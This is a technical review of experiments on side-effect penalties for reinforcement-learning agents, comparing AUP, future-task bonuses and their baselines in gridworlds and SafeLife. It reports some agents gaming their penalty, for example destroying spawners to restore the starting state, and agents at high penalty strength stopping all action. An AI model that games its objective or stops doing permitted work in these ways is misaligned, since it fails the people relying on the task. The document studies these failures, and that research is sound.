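In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues tested their bonus for keeping future tasks possible, with and without an imaginary reference agent. This agent follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode, so the comparison tests the value of having a baseline but not the value of the stepwise baseline that AUP uses.

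The environments were partly new. In this version of Sushi, the agent has a longer route to the goal if it interferes by taking the dish off the belt. In Vase, the vase now stands on the shortest path to a goal. Box is unchanged. In Soko-coin, which is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has two or three coins to collect and can push the boxes in its way into places from which it can't retrieve them.

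Some agents used exact values for the future tasks. Others used a small neural network that estimates how easily the agent can reach any goal from any state. The table shows the number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode, averaged over 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the network agents. It also includes an agent whose only bonus is for being able to return to its starting state.

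| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

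Adding the baseline reduced interference in Sushi from 1 to 0 with exact values and from 0.64 to 0.05 with the network. It did not change side effects in the other environments, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. This is strong evidence that the baseline removes the interference it was designed to remove, although the evidence again comes from a single environment.

The network was less reliable than the exact calculation. With three boxes, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. The exact method ran out of memory in that environment, so the network was the only way to get a result.

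This experiment was closer to practical use than the 2019 comparisons in two ways. First, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the network, which a designer could do without knowing the hidden score. Second, the agents had no model of ∅. They estimated its effects from the no-ops they had already tried, and assumed that a no-op would change nothing in states where they hadn't tried one.

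The results were similar to those with a perfect model of ∅, so the use of perfect models in 2019 is less of a concern. However, the assumption that nothing changes is correct almost everywhere in these grids, and it would be wrong much more often in a busy kitchen or on a road.

None of these environments includes an open door that the agent could close or a rescued vase that it could put back, so the experiments don't test whether Krakovna and colleagues are right to prefer this baseline to the stepwise one.

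### Testing the agent on other rewards

Later grid experiments have extended this work without comparing baselines. The most direct follow-up is *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, in which Turner and colleagues returned to Options and Damage. They measured how well the agent could do if people corrected it after ten steps, rather than checking only for a particular side effect. For a possible true reward R, the agent's score was the discounted R it had collected by then plus the discounted optimal value of R from the state it had reached.

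The experiment used the 2020 form of the penalty, with 20 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.01. Episodes no longer ended at the goal, so the agent could keep collecting its task reward, which was scaled down to compensate. The AUP agent and an ordinary agent were then scored on 1,000 new random rewards.

In Options, AUP did better on 780 of the 1,000 rewards, with an average advantage of 15.6. This gain is modest, since the maximum possible value for any of these rewards is 250 at γ = 0.996. In Damage, AUP did better on only 493, with an average advantage of 1.2 and a median just below zero. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two environments differ.

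This is the best test so far of the hope that preserving arbitrary goals will also preserve the correct one, and it gives mixed support. The test was also fairly easy, because the new rewards came from the same random distribution as the auxiliary ones. A reward that people care about may not resemble either.

Turner and colleagues tried one such reward, which gave 1 per step at the goal and subtracted 2 per step after the side effect. AUP outscored the ordinary agent by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. Most of this advantage comes from avoiding permanent damage, since losing 2 on every step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 500. When they reversed the sign of the reward, so that the side effect became desirable, AUP did worse than the ordinary agent by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. The gap was small because AUP had not yet caused the side effect when the correction came and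 could still do so afterwards.

They also tried dropping the absolute value, so that losses on some auxiliary rewards could cancel gains on others. The agent's behaviour didn't change in either environment. This fits the 2019 table, where AUP and the version that ignored gains differed only in Correction.

### Grids with other people in them

AUP measures what the agent can do, so a grid with no one else in it can't show one of its main limitations. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent partly for how well others could do. In one experiment, two agents each have to fetch materials, use the only key to enter a factory, make a box and leave. An agent that cares only about itself keeps the key. It scores −24, and the other agent, which can't finish, scores −123. Returning the key on the way out lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises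 the other's to −33. The first agent should therefore return the key if it gives the other's score a weight of more than 1/90, the threshold Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues calculated.

One of their reward functions does use a baseline, comparing each other agent's prospects with what they were in the starting state and giving no credit for improvements. In their example, an agent plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for the next agent. Without the baseline, it moves the doll closer to most of the others, but with the baseline it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them. Only the agents move the doll, so the example can't show the interference that a starting-state baseline causes when the world changes by itself.

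*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* tests a penalty much closer to AUP. It uses random auxiliary rewards and the stepwise baseline, but counts only decreases in attainable utility. A large water vat stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can smash it to take a shorter route. About 4% of the vats survived with only the task reward, compared with more than 99% with the penalty.

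In another version, a person is trapped in the vat and smashing it is the only way to free them. The agent with no penalty freed the person in about 99% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. The agent with the penalty freed them in 0.3%. Smashing the vat reduces what the agent can attain, and the penalty does not count what the trapped person would gain.

This changed with a second term that applies the same auxiliary Q-values to the trapped person's position and rewards the agent for raising them. With both terms, the agent freed the person in 99.8% of episodes and still left the vat alone when it was empty. Results were weaker in a more complicated layout with nobody to rescue, where the penalty raised the share of surviving vats only from 50% to 67%.

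## Experiments in SafeLife

Most of the agents in the earlier gridworlds could store their values in tables, and most of the levels contained a single side effect to avoid. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, random events and many fragile objects in each level. Because there are too many states for a table, the agents used neural networks to estimate their values.

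### The game

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game, which takes its physics from Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

A block of two by two living cells therefore never changes on its own, because each cell has three living neighbours. If the block loses one cell, the other three regenerate it, but if it loses two, the remaining two die.

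The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The squares around it freeze while it is there, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching. In "append" levels it earns points for creating living cells on blue squares, and in "prune" levels for removing red cells. It loses those points if its work is later undone. Green patterns don't affect its score, but they are often in the way. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

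Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with no penalty for side effects. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped acting haphazardly and concentrated on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task, but their side effects did not fall any further.

### A score that assumes inaction is harmless

A hidden score measures damage to the green patterns. To compute it, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level in which the agent does nothing for as many steps as the real episode lasted, then compare the green cells in the two versions.

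Both versions run for another 1,000 steps while the program records how often each square holds a green cell, because some patterns oscillate and others grow at random, which would make a single snapshot unreliable. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two maps, which is the smallest total penalty for shifting cells on one map until it matches the other. Moving a cell d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the total, or about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. A cell that has vanished or appeared adds 1.

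Destroying a block thus adds 4 to the score, which matches Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb for disturbing a green pattern. A block that loses one cell and grows it back adds nothing.

This score compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start of the episode, whereas the AUP penalty makes a new comparison with inaction at every step. The score therefore ignores any damage that the agent repairs before the end, but AUP may have penalised both the damage and the repair. Like other measures that use an inaction baseline, the score can also penalise an agent for preventing damage. If yellow cells would have overrun a green pattern, an agent that protects the pattern by fencing in the spawner gets a worse score.

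In a level without spawners, an agent that never acts gets a perfect score of zero. The score is based on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, so it is a poor test of whether doing nothing is the right baseline.

### How the 2020 agent learns

In the small grids, each auxiliary reward gave every state its own random number. Turner and colleagues judged that an agent would need far too much experience to learn the Q-values of such a reward in SafeLife, so they generated a simpler one.

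1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, spread over eight levels, and stores what it sees as small greyscale images.
2. An autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, learns to compress each image to a single number and to rebuild the image from that number as well as it can.
3. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. Nobody decides what it should represent.
4. For one million steps, the agent learns to collect this reward, and a network learns the corresponding Q-values. The network then stays fixed.
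5. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new agent learns the task from R_AUP, while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

In the last stage, the penalty compares each action with the no-op. With one auxiliary reward, the unscaled penalty is λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent destroys a cell, and the network estimates the auxiliary Q-value at 11.4 for that action and 12 for ∅. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.06. The network estimates a Q-value for every action, so the agent can obtain Q(s, ∅) without standing still or simulating anything. An inaction baseline from the start of the episode would require running a second copy of the level alongside the first. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this suitable for scoring but not for training.

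The penalty is the difference between two estimates, one for the action and one for inaction, and a modest error in either could be larger than the real difference. Turner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn this difference directly.

The discount factor of 0.97 is another limitation. A consequence 100 steps away keeps only about 5% of its weight, and episodes can last several hundred steps. The penalty may therefore barely reflect damage that spreads slowly, even if that damage is obvious in the final score.

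### Results on four tasks

The main baseline is an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, without a side-effect penalty. The AUP agent uses the same algorithm. Turner and colleagues trained agents on four sets of eight levels with several random seeds, for 18 runs in most comparisons. They tuned the settings only on append-still-easy and used them everywhere. The table gives AUP's results relative to the PPO baseline.

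| Task | What the levels contain | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Blue squares to fill, no spawners | 27.8% | Somewhat higher |
| prune-still-easy | Red cells to remove, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | As append-still-easy, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Blue squares to fill, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, by very different amounts. It did best on the task used for tuning, so 27.8% may not be typical. The append-spawn result is more impressive because random growth makes that task the hardest. AUP's episodes there were only 67% as long as PPO's, which left less time to do damage, but its side effects per step were still about 42% lower.

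In append-still, AUP was slow as well as less successful. Its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO.

All the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, so the averages show that the method can produce safer behaviour in familiar levels, but not how well that behaviour carries over to new ones.

### A random projection and a penalty on change

To find out how much the autoencoder mattered, Turner and colleagues also trained an agent whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. This agent was mediocre in append-still-easy. It matched PPO on both reward and side effects in prune-still-easy, and did slightly worse than the main AUP agent on both in append-still.

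The paper contradicts itself about this agent in append-spawn. One sentence lists it among the agents that did "extremely poorly", while another reports that it matched AUP on reward and eliminated 48% of PPO's side effects. The paper's discussion supports the second account. If that account is right, even a very crude auxiliary reward can sometimes work.

Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks without spawners, it earned less reward than AUP but caused few side effects, and fewer than AUP in two of them. We would expect this, since nothing in those levels changes much unless the agent changes it. In append-spawn, where the world changes by itself, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

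Wainwright and Eckersley had already seen a similar failure with their own starting-state penalty. In levels with spawners, the agent received large penalties soon after each episode began, whatever it did, and these outweighed the reward for the task. The agent also had an incentive to return the level to its original condition, so in an otherwise empty region it would destroy the spawners to stop them from producing new cells.

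This is the same interference problem as in the sushi restaurant, but in an environment that wasn't designed to demonstrate it. It is good evidence against comparing raw states with the starting state in a changing world. But these penalties count altered cells, whereas AUP compares attainable utilities, so the experiments don't show how AUP would behave with a starting-state baseline.

### Larger penalties and more auxiliary rewards

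Turner and colleagues then varied AUP's settings in append-still-easy. With the default settings, AUP achieved 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. In the main experiment, which used a different sample of levels and averaged results differently, AUP had 27.8% of PPO's side effects on the same task. Data in the paper's appendix also suggest that performance is sensitive to which levels the generator produces.

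The sweep includes a better test of generalization, in which every episode takes place in a new level. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even AUP's worst configuration scored lower on side effects than PPO at every number tested. When every episode used a new level and the autoencoder kept 16 numbers instead of one, AUP could still reduce side effects considerably without losing reward.

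The researchers tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards, and performance was poor with more than two. This surprised them, because additional auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids. The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since a larger and more varied set should be more likely to protect whatever people care about.

As expected, the agent was more cautious when the final penalty strength λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. An agent that doesn't move gets a perfect side-effect score in these levels, so the score means little unless we also look at the reward.

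Lindner and colleagues predicted that in a chaotic environment an impact penalty would either stop the agent from acting or fail to prevent damage. SafeLife is chaotic by design, but in append-spawn a penalty with λ = 0.1 prevented damage and still let the agent act. The compressed images may have helped by hiding much of the harmless variation. The sweep doesn't show how wide the useful range of λ is, because it included no final value below 0.1 and used a task without spawners.

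### Why it might work

Turner and colleagues offer several hypotheses but tested none of them directly. One is that optimal values are correlated across rewards, so destroying a pattern would lower the optimal value for most rewards, including whichever one the autoencoder produced. This conjecture fits the success of a single auxiliary reward but does not explain the poor results with four and eight auxiliary rewards.

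They also suspect that the penalty guides learning. AUP began training on R_AUP only at step 1.1 million, yet in append-still-easy it caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million and was ahead by 2.8 million. An extra signal that speeds up learning acts as a shaping reward. Designers usually need to know the task to construct one, so it would be strange if a randomly generated reward worked as one.

They speculate that the autoencoder's single number cannot represent a large collection of levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy and its Q-values hard to learn. Rewards built from more numbers were also harder to learn. In both explanations, the problem is the quality of the estimates, not the definition of AUP. These explanations may well be right, but they make it harder for SafeLife results to count against the theory, since any failure could be due to a badly trained network.

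AUP may also work partly by simply penalizing action in general, because the penalty for ∅ is always zero and errors in the network will usually give other actions at least a small penalty. A general penalty on acting would discourage needless creation and destruction of cells even if the auxiliary reward measured nothing useful. An agent with a fixed penalty for every action except ∅ would have been an easy way to check this, but the experiment didn't include one. The random projection and the autoencoder gave different results, which suggests that the choice of auxiliary reward does matter, at least in some tasks.

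Turner has since become more sceptical of describing rewards as goals. In a note added to a post about the paper, Turner calls this description a misconception and compares reward signals to a learning rate for each piece of data. On this view, R_AUP affects how training changes the agent's network, but the trained agent may not be trying to maximise it. If so, proofs about optimal policies for R_AUP are a less reliable guide to SafeLife agents than to the planners in small grids, which calculated the penalty before acting.

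### The baseline was never varied

Both AUP agents in this study compared each action with the no-op, ∅. The researchers varied the auxiliary reward, the number of auxiliary rewards, the encoding size, the number of levels and λ, but not the reference action. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much of its success depends on the no-op.

The state-change agent can't show the effect of the baseline alone, because it also measures change differently. A proper test would keep the same auxiliary network and replace Q(s, ∅) with another baseline, such as the average Q-value of all the actions. Append-spawn would be the most informative task for this test. The other three would be of limited use for comparing baselines, because their levels barely change by themselves.

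Turner and colleagues also left out SafeLife's navigation levels, where the agent has to cross either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones that grow back. Those levels would test whether the penalty can distinguish lasting damage from temporary disturbance. Wainwright and Eckersley had found them difficult even for agents without a penalty.

### Later work in large environments

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, also used SafeLife. They trained one agent solely to avoid side effects, then penalised a second agent, which had a task, for choosing actions with different probabilities from the first. The penalty therefore measures departure from the first agent's behaviour and gives the no-op action ∅ no special role.

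They tested their agents on 100 levels not used in training, a stricter test than AUP's main comparison. A cautious agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without further training. In prune levels with spawners, these guided agents learned the task, while an agent with a simple impact penalty caused few side effects but largely failed at it. However, the cautious agent learned from SafeLife's side-effect signal, which AUP does not use.

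No published study from 2021 to 2026 appears to have compared AUP's no-op with another baseline in a large environment. Turner and colleagues returned to small grids in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* because SafeLife is far too large for the exact calculations they wanted.

In 2026, Overman and Bayati varied the baseline action of an AUP-style penalty at a larger scale. But they compared cautious alternatives using scores from language models instead of Q-values, so their results don't settle whether ∅ is the right choice for AUP.
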